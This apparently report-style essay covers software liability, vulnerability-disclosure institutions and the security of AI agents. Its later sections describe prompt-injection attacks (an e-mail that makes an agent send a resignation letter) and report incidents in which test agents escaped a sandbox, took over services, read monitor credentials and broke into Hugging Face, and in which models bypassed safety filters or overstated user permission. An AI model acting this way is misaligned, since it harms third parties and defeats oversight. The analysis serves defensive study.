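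Several changes then came within a few years. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA showed how much unencrypted traffic governments were collecting. In 2014 Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results. In 2015 the US government ordered its agencies to encrypt their public websites, and at the end of that year the non-profit project Let's Encrypt started issuing free certificates that software could install and renew automatically. From July 2018 Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure".

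No single change was responsible, but together they made encryption almost free and made going without it embarrassing. A handful of browser makers could do this because nearly all web users used their browsers. The large backbone providers hold a roughly similar position in routing, which helps explain why RPKI now works better than one would expect from its filtering figures.

For forged addresses, Luckie and colleagues think equipment makers could play the equivalent role by shipping routers with filtering switched on. They suggest that the US government could push for this through its purchasing, as it had pushed for encryption on its own sites. They also heard that one set of federal purchasing rules for cloud services nearly required filtering, but that cloud providers, many of which sell protection against floods of traffic, had the requirement removed at the end of the process because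 it was "too hard to implement".

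## Which security institutions came late, lost support or cannot keep up?

In 1998, Zatko told the senators that software makers carried no liability for insecure products. This was only a slight simplification, because customers who lost money through a flaw could rarely recover it from the company that wrote the software. Governments took another quarter of a century to start changing this, and they were nearly as slow to make companies report break-ins. Meanwhile, several existing security institutions lost funding, members or legal backing.

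### Why customers could not sue

Suppose a flaw in an accounting program lets a thief empty a company's bank account. The company could try to sue the program's maker for breach of contract or for carelessness, but American law made both kinds of lawsuit difficult.

The contract was usually a licence that the customer accepted when installing the program. In it, the vendor typically promised nothing about quality and limited any claim to the purchase price. In 2000 Washington State's supreme court upheld such a licence in *Mortenson v. Timberline Software*. A bug in Timberline's bidding program had led Mortenson, a construction company, to bid $1.95 million less than it intended. Timberline had known about the bug and sent a newer version to some other customers, but Mortenson could still claim no more than it had paid for the software.

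Suing software makers for carelessness was no easier. In most American states, such a suit cannot recover a purely financial loss without injury or property damage, and in most break-ins victims lose money or data. Under a stricter rule, manufacturers must pay for injuries from defective products even if they were careful, but courts doubted that software was a product. The customer also had to prove that the thief got in through a flaw in the software and not through a weak password.

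There are good arguments for exempting volunteers and software makers who take reasonable care from liability, but they don't justify exempting everyone. Nobody knows how to write a large program without flaws, so liability without exemptions would make even careful companies pay. Volunteers write many of the programs that businesses depend on and give them away. Customers who leave patches uninstalled are partly to blame for what follows. In 2002 the National Research Council suggested that American lawmakers consider making vendors more liable for break-ins, and in 2023 the Biden administration proposed liability for companies that fail to take reasonable precautions. Neither proposal became law.

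### Europe's two laws

The European Union's 1985 Product Liability Directive did not clearly cover software. Its 2024 replacement does, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. The new directive applies to products that reach the market after that date and exempts free software developed outside a business.

The new directive removes several obstacles American customers faced. A licence cannot exclude liability. A maker cannot reduce what it owes by pointing out that a hacker exploited the flaw, and it can be liable for failing to supply a security update that the product needed to stay safe. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they can presume the product was defective.

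However, only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property, or destroyed or corrupted data. Data used for work doesn't count, and neither does a purely financial loss, so the company with the empty bank account would get nothing. The directive will help someone injured by a hacked heating system much more than the victims of an ordinary break-in.

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with what makers must tell the authorities. Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting:

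1. Within 24 hours of learning about the attacks, the company sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends a fuller notification.
3. Within 14 days of having a fix or workaround, it sends a final report.

The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Companies must also report severe incidents that affect the security of their products. These duties cover products already on sale, while most of the act's other rules apply only to products sold from December 2027.

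The 24-hour deadline has reopened the old argument about who should know about an unpatched flaw. In October 2023, about fifty security specialists warned in an open letter that governments would accumulate unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and hackers could steal. The final law lets the response team that first receives a report delay sharing it when there are good security reasons. This reduces the number of people who see the report, but the first team still receives it.

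### America's unfinished reporting rule

In the United States, reporting a break-in to the government remained mostly voluntary for decades after CERT/CC began operating. Two attacks persuaded Congress to require more reporting, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In 2020 investigators found that intruders had entered federal agencies' systems through an update to SolarWinds's network software. In 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which then shut down a major fuel pipeline.

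President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act on 15 March 2022. The act left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American networks. CISA had two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

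CISA published its proposed incident reporting rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. It had to cancel public meetings planned for March 2026 because its parent department had run out of funding, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). The rule reached the White House for review on 1 October. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it was still there on 10 November. More than four and a half years after the law passed, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

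Under the rule, companies in sectors such as energy and transport would have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Many companies asked for a narrower scope and for closer agreement with other reporting rules. Their concern about duplication is reasonable, because companies listed on American stock exchanges already have to tell investors about major incidents, and one break-in could require several reports while staff are still trying to stop it. It is unclear how much CISA has changed the rule in response, because the final text is not public, as Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

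The voluntary system has the same incentive problem as filtering forged packets. A company's report of a break-in mostly helps others. As Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said, "one organization's detection is another's protection." But the company that reports has to spend time and risk embarrassment.

### The database that stopped trying to be complete

CVE entries originally did little more than identify a flaw. Since 2005 the standards institute NIST has run the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds details administrators need, such as how severe the flaw is and which versions of a product have it. Many commercial security tools rely on this information. New CVE entries reach the database within about an hour, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026), but people then have to analyse them.

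In February 2024 the analysts suddenly fell behind. NIST blamed the growing number of flaws and a change in support from other agencies. It hired a contractor and expected to clear the backlog by the end of September, but didn't. By the following spring it was processing flaws at about its old rate, which was no longer fast enough to keep up with new ones.

Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). That month NIST announced that it would stop trying to analyse every CVE and would instead select them by risk. According to the security news site The Hacker News (2026), NIST moved unanalysed flaws from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely adding its own severity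 score when the organisation that issued the CVE had already provided one. Anyone can e-mail NIST to ask it to analyse an entry it has skipped.

This was probably the best use of the staff NIST had, since attackers never exploit most flaws. But readers now get a second opinion on how serious a flaw is in fewer cases, and the organisation issuing a CVE is often the product's own vendor, which has a reason to make the flaw look less serious.

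In August 2026 NIST published 30 questions about how to rebuild the National Vulnerability Database with more automation and AI, with answers due by 13 October. In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposes four structural changes that would rebuild the CVE system as well as the database.

### CVE's last-minute rescue

CVE nearly lost its funding in 2025. The US government pays MITRE to run the list, and on 15 April MITRE warned the programme's board that the contract would expire the next day. Overnight, CISA extended the contract by 11 months.

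Some board members had already been preparing an independent CVE Foundation, which they announced on 16 April, and the EU opened its own vulnerability database that May. Neither has replaced CVE, which also outlived the 11-month extension. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a plan the agency published in September 2026 to make the records more accurate and complete, covering governance, participation, data systems and the content of the records. But critics had complained that CVE was a single point of failure, according to *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026), and CISA, an American agency, still directs it.

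The number of flaws has grown faster than the programme expected. MITRE and its partners published about 40,000 CVEs in 2024. By mid-September 2026 they had published more than 67,000 for the year, and O'Flaherty cites a forecast of 96,000 by the end of December. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the total had passed 100,000 by 18 November. If the two counts are comparable, the pace rose from about 260 a day before mid-September to about 500 a day afterwards.

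In November, MITRE acknowledged that 87% of its own recent CVE records had inaccurate publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). The error comes from an old system that MITRE plans to retire in 2027. It makes it harder to measure how soon attacks follow publication, particularly now that the gap may be only minutes.

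### The board that investigated break-ins

Response teams help victims recover, but for decades nobody had the job of publicly investigating why major break-ins happened. In February 2022, on President Biden's orders, the US Department of Homeland Security created the Cyber Safety Review Board to do this. Its members were officials and industry experts who served alongside their regular jobs, and they could not compel anyone to testify.

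The board's best-known report, from spring 2024, examined how Chinese hackers had read American officials' e-mail through Microsoft's online service. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and had an inadequate security culture. A month later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Microsoft had announced a security programme before the report, so the board does not deserve all the credit, but few companies of that size had received such blunt public criticism from a government body.

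On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The department said it wanted to end the misuse of resources. The dismissals stopped the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies. Some criticisms of the board were reasonable, including that some members worked for competitors of the companies under review, but changing the membership could have addressed that problem. The department was able to dismiss all the members by memo because Congress had never required the board to exist.

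### A law with an expiry date

Companies that detect an attack can warn others by sharing details such as the addresses it came from. Their lawyers may worry that sharing will lead to a privacy lawsuit or look like collusion between competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from both when they share such details with the government or each other. Congress gave it a ten-year life, and it has depended on short renewals since then:

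| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The law expired |
| November 2025 | Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It expired again |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signed a renewal until 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | A temporary funding bill moved the date to 11 December 2026 |

The US law on sharing cybersecurity information has lapsed twice, and on 23 November it was still due to expire on 11 December, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (Orrick, 2026) gives the dates of the second lapse, and *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the latest extension.

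Hardly anyone in the dispute objects to the law itself. The White House wants a ten-year renewal, and 35 business groups asked for the same in November (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if Congress also restricts CISA, whose past work on disinformation he considers a threat to free speech. The House included a ten-year renewal in its annual defence bill, but the Senate did not.

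The damage so far seems small. Computer Weekly judged that the first lapse had a limited effect on sharing. The February renewal applied retroactively from September 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), so companies that kept sharing during the gaps regained their protection. They could not have counted on that at the time. After the first lapse, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another and review how they share information.

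### When a fix gives the flaw away

Embargoes depend on other people taking a while to find the same flaw, and on attackers needing time after a patch is released to work out what it fixed. AI has made both less certain.

Volunteers on open-source projects often discuss a proposed patch in public before releasing it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, had considered a week or two a reasonable wait. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes his report that, about ten minutes after one recent fix became public, his website was receiving probes for the flaw. He took this to mean that automated programs were watching public code. The probes were only attempts, and one website can't show how common such attempts are.

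Other cases suggest that Madhavapeddy's was not a fluke. According to Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026), researchers reported a flaw in the web server nginx on 10 March 2026, and a patch came out on the 24th. The same day, an AI program that monitors code changes detected the fix and produced a test that crashed unpatched servers. Crashing a server is much easier than taking control of it, but after two weeks of secrecy under the embargo, users had no head start in patching. The Decoder reports that a researcher named Anand used AI to turn a published patch for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. By comparison, Verizon's 2025 report put the median repair time for flaws in firewalls and similar devices at 32 days.

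Anand also reported a flaw that let shoppers at an online store pay nothing, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. After eleven honest reports, it is hard to believe that no criminals knew about the flaw, though it may have been unusually easy to find. We can't tell from the reports how many criminals knew, and neither side in the old dispute over full disclosure had such figures either. If many people can find a flaw within weeks, an embargo of several months protects users much less than it used to.

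### Too many reports

Maintainers first had trouble with false reports. The project behind curl, a file-transfer program built into a vast number of devices, received about two security reports a week in the first half of 2025. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that a fifth were worthless text written by AI and that only about 5% described a real vulnerability. Several people still had to spend time checking each report. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

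The reports later improved, which created more work. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote in spring 2026 that the team was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Most were correct, so the team had to bring in more maintainers. Companies face the same increase. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed 1,411 flaws, compared with 172 a year earlier.

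People disagree about what to do. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Madhavapeddy wants open-source projects to patch and release faster. Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed cannot override the need for a process based on people and trust. Project Zero is already shortening its deadlines. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra accepts AI for finding flaws, but told Poireault that he would not yet trust it to repair critical systems.

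Fox's and Madhavapeddy's positions conflict less than they seem to. Trusted people can take their time while a flaw is secret, but once a fix is public, the project needs to release it almost immediately. An open-source project could do both by preparing fixes in private, but it would lose some of the outside reviewers who catch bad patches, and users would still have to install the patch before attackers had studied it.

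### One funder, volunteers and slow attackers

| Institution | One funder or sponsor | Volunteers | Slow attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | US government | Many companies and projects issue numbers unpaid | Partly, since a late number delays warnings |
| National Vulnerability Database | US government | No | Yes, since analysis by hand takes time |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | One US department | Members had other jobs | No, it studied past attacks |
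| 2015 information-sharing law | Needs Congress to renew it | Companies choose whether to share | Partly, since warnings must arrive in time |
| Open-source embargoes | No | Often | Yes |

Dependence on the US government caused the most abrupt failures, though not all lasted. CISA funded CVE overnight because everybody could see when its contract would expire. The NVD's backlog had no deadline, and after two years NIST lowered its goal instead of catching up. Volunteers are harder to replace because nobody is responsible for recruiting more when reports increase. More money would help the NVD and the maintainers, but it would not restore the days users once had to install a patch.

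Institutions that were quick to set up were often easy to stop. A presidential order created the review board, and a memo was enough to remove its members. CERT/CC was an exception, since it began with a handshake and survived. Legislation offers only some protection, because the information-sharing law came with an expiry date and the reporting law still has no final rule. Europe's liability directive should be harder to undo, because repealing it would take new EU legislation, but it came 39 years after the earlier version, which left it unclear whether software was covered.

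## Are AI agents being deployed with known weaknesses in the same way?

CVE numbers, embargoes and disclosure deadlines were designed for flaws that somebody can eventually patch. Prompt injection, the best-known weakness of AI agents, comes from the way language models work. Companies and individuals are deploying agents even though no developer has found a patch that removes this weakness.

### Instructions and data in one stream

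A language model receives a prompt, which is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and repeatedly predicts the next token until it has produced an answer. To make an agent, a developer adds software that looks for commands in the model's output, such as "open the inbox" or "send this message", and carries them out.

An agent's prompt combines text from several sources. The developer writes general instructions, the user adds a request, and the software pastes in whatever the agent has opened, such as a web page or an e-mail. The developer can label these parts and train the model to give the instructions priority, but this only makes the model less likely to obey the wrong part. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model makes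 no inherent distinction between data and instructions.

The 1988 worm exploited a similar problem in the finger service. Websites later suffered from SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a form field meant for ordinary text, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending the site's own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A prompt, however, has no separate place for text that the model must not obey.

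OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example that the company found in its own testing. The agent can read a user's e-mail and also send it:

1. An attacker e-mails the user a message containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.
2. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply.
3. While doing this, the agent comes across the attacker's message, whose text enters the prompt.
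4. The model treats the message as an order from the user and produces a command to send the letter.
5. The mail program sends it, because the agent is working in the user's account.

The agent resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the out-of-office reply. The attacker needed only the user's e-mail address, and the mail program worked as its makers intended.

Real attacks have come to resemble scams more than computer code. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an e-mail that outside researchers reported in 2025. The e-mail was written as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, and it stated that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". When a user asked ChatGPT to research that day's e-mails about a new employee process, the attack worked half the time.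 Filters usually miss such messages because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie.

### A risk accepted in writing

OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. It already had defences, including a mode in which the agent cannot use the owner's accounts. Within days, Fortune (2025) reported that people were posting successful injections, one of which used hidden "copy to clipboard" actions.

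That December OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It acknowledged that the agent gave attackers more to aim at and called this a trade-off. The company kept the agent available, worked on its defences, and advised users to limit its access to their accounts and avoid broad requests such as dealing with all their e-mail. OpenAI knowingly accepted the risk and recorded this at the time, whereas what we know of the internet designers' reasons comes mostly from interviews decades later.

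Officials take a similar view of the flaw. David C thinks it may never be fully removed and advises organisations that cannot tolerate the remaining risk to consider not using a language model. In a public competition that NIST helped analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents and succeeded at least once against each of the 13 leading models they attacked, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for programmers, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

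Organisations are giving agents more important work. CISA (2026) described them in May as increasingly integrated into "mission-critical environments". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, wrote in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that agents are being deployed rapidly while security solutions "strive to keep pace".

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is the clearest case of people adopting an agent before it had adequate safeguards. The programmer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. It runs on a user's own machine, takes requests through messaging apps, and can manage calendars, summarise e-mail and send reminders. *Agents Unleashed* traces its sudden popularity to a post on the technology site Hacker News in late January 2026.

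By 26 August, about 388,000 people had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub and about 81,000 had copied its code, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. A star works like a bookmark, and people may copy code without running it, so neither figure shows how many agents are running.

Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, gives a better indication of use in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. Between 27 January and 8 February, Cruz observed more than 30,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. That is about half the number of computers on the internet in 1988. Exposing an installation makes an attacker's work easier, but does not necessarily mean that somebody has broken into it. Cruz adds that even OpenClaw's creator warned that it was not safe for everyone.

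The Vibeish's *200K GitHub Stars in 90 Days, Then Everything Broke*, a polemic to be read with some caution, reports that OpenClaw's marketplace had 1,184 malicious packages by February. It also reports that Meta banned the agent from its corporate networks and that Cisco called its abilities groundbreaking but its security "an absolute nightmare." OpenAI then hired Steinberger.

OpenClaw's users resemble the university departments that connected unpatched workstations in 1990, except that many OpenClaw users had a warning from the program's author. They also had a good reason to ignore the warning, since an assistant that cannot reach someone's messages and calendar is not very useful.

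### Harder to fool

Agents became much more resistant to prompt injection during 2026. In February, the AI developer Anthropic published prompt injection results for its model Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

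If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in about 86% of cases within ten attempts. They did not reach that rate even after 200 attempts, so some tasks were evidently easy to hijack and others very hard. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how safe an agent is in a particular job.

Anthropic's later model Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser tests, which The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even with no successes in 129 independent tests, the true success rate for attacks could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The result also depended on two layers of software around the model, one to detect hidden instructions and one to block dangerous actions. Without them, attackers succeeded 3.7% of the time.

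OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September, resisted 99.79% of the attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but criminals can send many e-mails. If an e-mail as effective as the average test attack reached a million Astra agents, about 2,100 would follow its instructions. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI generated its attacks with a specially trained model and most criminals' e-mails would probably be less effective.

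The security company Gray Swan also tested Astra, using 1,810 attacks from competitions earlier in the year. It estimated that attackers would succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, down from 27.0% for the previous model. These attacks predate Astra, and NIST found that attacks that beat a robust model often work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Old attacks may therefore make a new model look safer than it would be against someone attacking it directly.

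An informal trial described by Willison is consistent with the laboratories' figures. Strangers tried 6,000 times to trick an e-mail agent running on Opus 4.6 into revealing a secret, and failed every time. Willison concludes that developers' training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against using an agent where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

### How closely the two cases match

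| | Early internet | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar** | | |
| Connection | Sites connected first and added firewalls later | Owners connect mail and files before limits are mature |
| Trust | Software believed the address in a packet | A model may obey any text it receives |
| Pressure to ship | Cerf had a network to get running, and vendors had markets to win | Developers release agents while still working on defences |
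| **Easier now** | | |
| Updates | Each owner had to install a patch | One developer can update a hosted model for everyone |
| Institutions | None until 1988 | Response teams and security agencies already exist |
| **Harder now** | | |
| Repair | A patch could remove most flaws | No patch removes prompt injection |
| Source of harm | People attacked or made mistakes | An agent can also overstep by itself |
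| Attackers | Often students and hobbyists | Criminals are already building tools |
| Recall | Old machines stayed online | Copies of published models stay in use |

The two cases are most alike in what each system trusts. Berkeley's login software trusted an address that the sender supplied, and an agent can treat a sentence in an e-mail as its user's instruction, although anyone could have written it. Tang and Saadé (2026), in a Microsoft-funded study, *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, think the main danger is that people will keep trusting agents before anyone has dealt with the risks to the wider system.

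A hosted model has the advantage of running on its developer's computers, so the developer can update it without users installing anything. Slammer, by comparison, spread among machines whose owners had not installed an available patch. After finding a new class of injections in late 2025, OpenAI trained a more resistant model and gave it to every Atlas user. It has since built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which it keeps separate from its public models, and used it to produce injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to them. But a better model does not protect an OpenClaw owner who has left the program open to the internet, because the software around the model still runs on the owner's machine.

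The existing security agencies have also responded sooner than anyone did to Metcalfe's memo. In January, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. On 1 May, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published 30 pages of guidance, the five countries' first specifically on agents, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). It came less than four years after prompt injection was named. But the guidance is advice and does not itself fix any weaknesses, and tens of thousands of people had installed OpenClaw before it was published.

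The most serious difference is the lack of a patch. Programmers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but it was at its worst around 2010. It became rare after a decade of break-ins because website builders adopted better defaults. David C fears a similar wave of break-ins through AI applications. If it comes, engineers will be able to make attacks rarer and less damaging, but they will have no defense as dependable as separating commands from data.

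Agents can also break the limits set for them without an operator or attacker telling them to, which is called a control incident. People caused accidents on the early internet too, as when network 7007 spread false routes, but its routers were following rules that engineers could inspect. OpenAI tested Astra on office tasks that it had deliberately made confusing. Under the default rules for asking the user's permission, 3.0% ended in an outcome such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, down from 8.0% for the previous model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored.

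Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August 2026 criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents. Criminals have thirty years' experience of making money from break-ins, so agents probably won't have the long period of mostly harmless mischief that the early internet had.

Central updates help less when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has them can run a copy. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its weights, and NIST found its models easier to hijack than leading American ones. NIST tricked them more often into sending fraudulent e-mails, running malicious programs and giving away users' passwords. A developer can publish a more resistant version but cannot withdraw the old one. Users who notice the new version can switch, but the record of default passwords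 on devices such as cameras suggests that many will not.

### Incentives, ignorance and the cost of waiting

One explanation for the repetition is that developers understand the danger but have little reason to wait. David C mentions a simple rule that would prevent much of the harm. When a model processes text from someone, it should have only the powers that its owner would give that person. An agent reading a stranger's e-mail then could not send a resignation letter, because nobody lets strangers send mail from their account. But according to The Record, one of the rule's proposers admitted that it would also "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A company that adopted it alone would sell a less useful product than its competitors, while users bear much of the loss when an agent is hijacked. Ross Anderson described the same split between those who can protect a system and those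 who suffer when it fails.

This fits the developers better than their customers. CIO Dive reports that many companies adopted agents without fully understanding their flaws, and David C finds that even experienced web programmers misunderstand prompt injection. As in 1990, the seller often accepts the risk on behalf of a buyer who cannot judge it. But not all the incentives are bad. Developers now publish how often attacks succeed against their models, and NIST found large differences between models, so a careful buyer can at least compare them, which buyers of Unix workstations had no similar way to do.

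The main argument for deploying agents now is that waiting would mean losing their benefits. The Frontier Model Forum points to economic and scientific opportunities, though it represents companies that sell agents. Early use also helps developers improve their defences. OpenAI, for example, can imitate attacks it sees and train its models to resist them. Cerf defended leaving cryptography out of the internet on similar grounds.

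This is a good argument against holding back every agent until someone solves prompt injection, which may never happen, but a much weaker defence of giving agents broad powers. NIST warns that poor security could itself slow adoption, so the same benefits are also a reason to take more care. In guidance quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, the five countries ask organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. An agent that drafts e-mails but leaves the user to send them would still save most of the work, and it could resign on the user's behalf only if the user sent the letter without reading it.

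## Who responds when an AI agent causes or suffers a security incident?

CERT/CC's first caller in 1988 knew that someone had broken into its computers and wanted to find out how. A company that an AI agent has harmed needs the same kind of help, but whom it should call depends on what went wrong:

- An outsider hijacks an agent, for instance with an e-mail like the one that made OpenAI's test agent write a resignation letter.
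- An agent breaks its limits without anyone telling it to, which is a control incident.
- An attacker sends an agent to break into somebody else's systems.

Existing response teams can handle a hijacked agent or an attacker's agent much as they handle other break-ins. Control incidents are harder to handle because the company running the agent has most of the evidence but may not know that anything happened, while the victim may not know which company to ask. Several control incidents came to light in the summer of 2026.

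### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company noticed the attack because software that uses a language model to sort security alerts had connected several suspicious signals. It fixed the vulnerabilities, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. It did not know which model the attacker had used, but supposed it was either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safeguards or one whose weights anyone can download.

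Nobody had ordered the attack. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and the agents went looking for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped through flaws in a program that supplied them with software, found Hugging Face users' login details on the public internet, and used those and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems.

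OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July alerts did not know how much this mattered |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network | Staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
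| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised another alert | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

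The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face on 11 July. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those logins after an intruder took them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Until then, the two companies had been investigating the same break-in separately, as scientists on DECnet had separately studied the same worm in 1989.

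OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July, a day after making the connection, so the delay was in recognising the problem rather than disclosing it. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and promises rules on which agent behaviour staff must escalate and who can order a shutdown. The hours between the alert on 19 July and the first shutdown also mattered, because in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

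OpenAI published this 37-page report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI had asked to examine the agents' behaviour, published 91 pages of their own the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot".

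The outside investigation was narrow, although it revealed more than victims of ordinary break-ins usually learn. Its three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). One of them counted about 1,200 agents using the message board between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the alert on 19 July. The investigators were better placed to explain what the agents did than why OpenAI took so long to stop them.

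### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were doing hacking exercises, and their instructions said they had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left them connected to the internet.

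Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. It identified the three cases on the 24th, notified Irregular and the victims on the 27th, and published on the 30th. That was a quick response once the review began, but the earliest break-ins dated from April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic noticed, and the two victims it could reach at first had detected nothing. Automatic checks at PyPI, the public library of Python software, caught part of one attack and removed a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it before it was removed.

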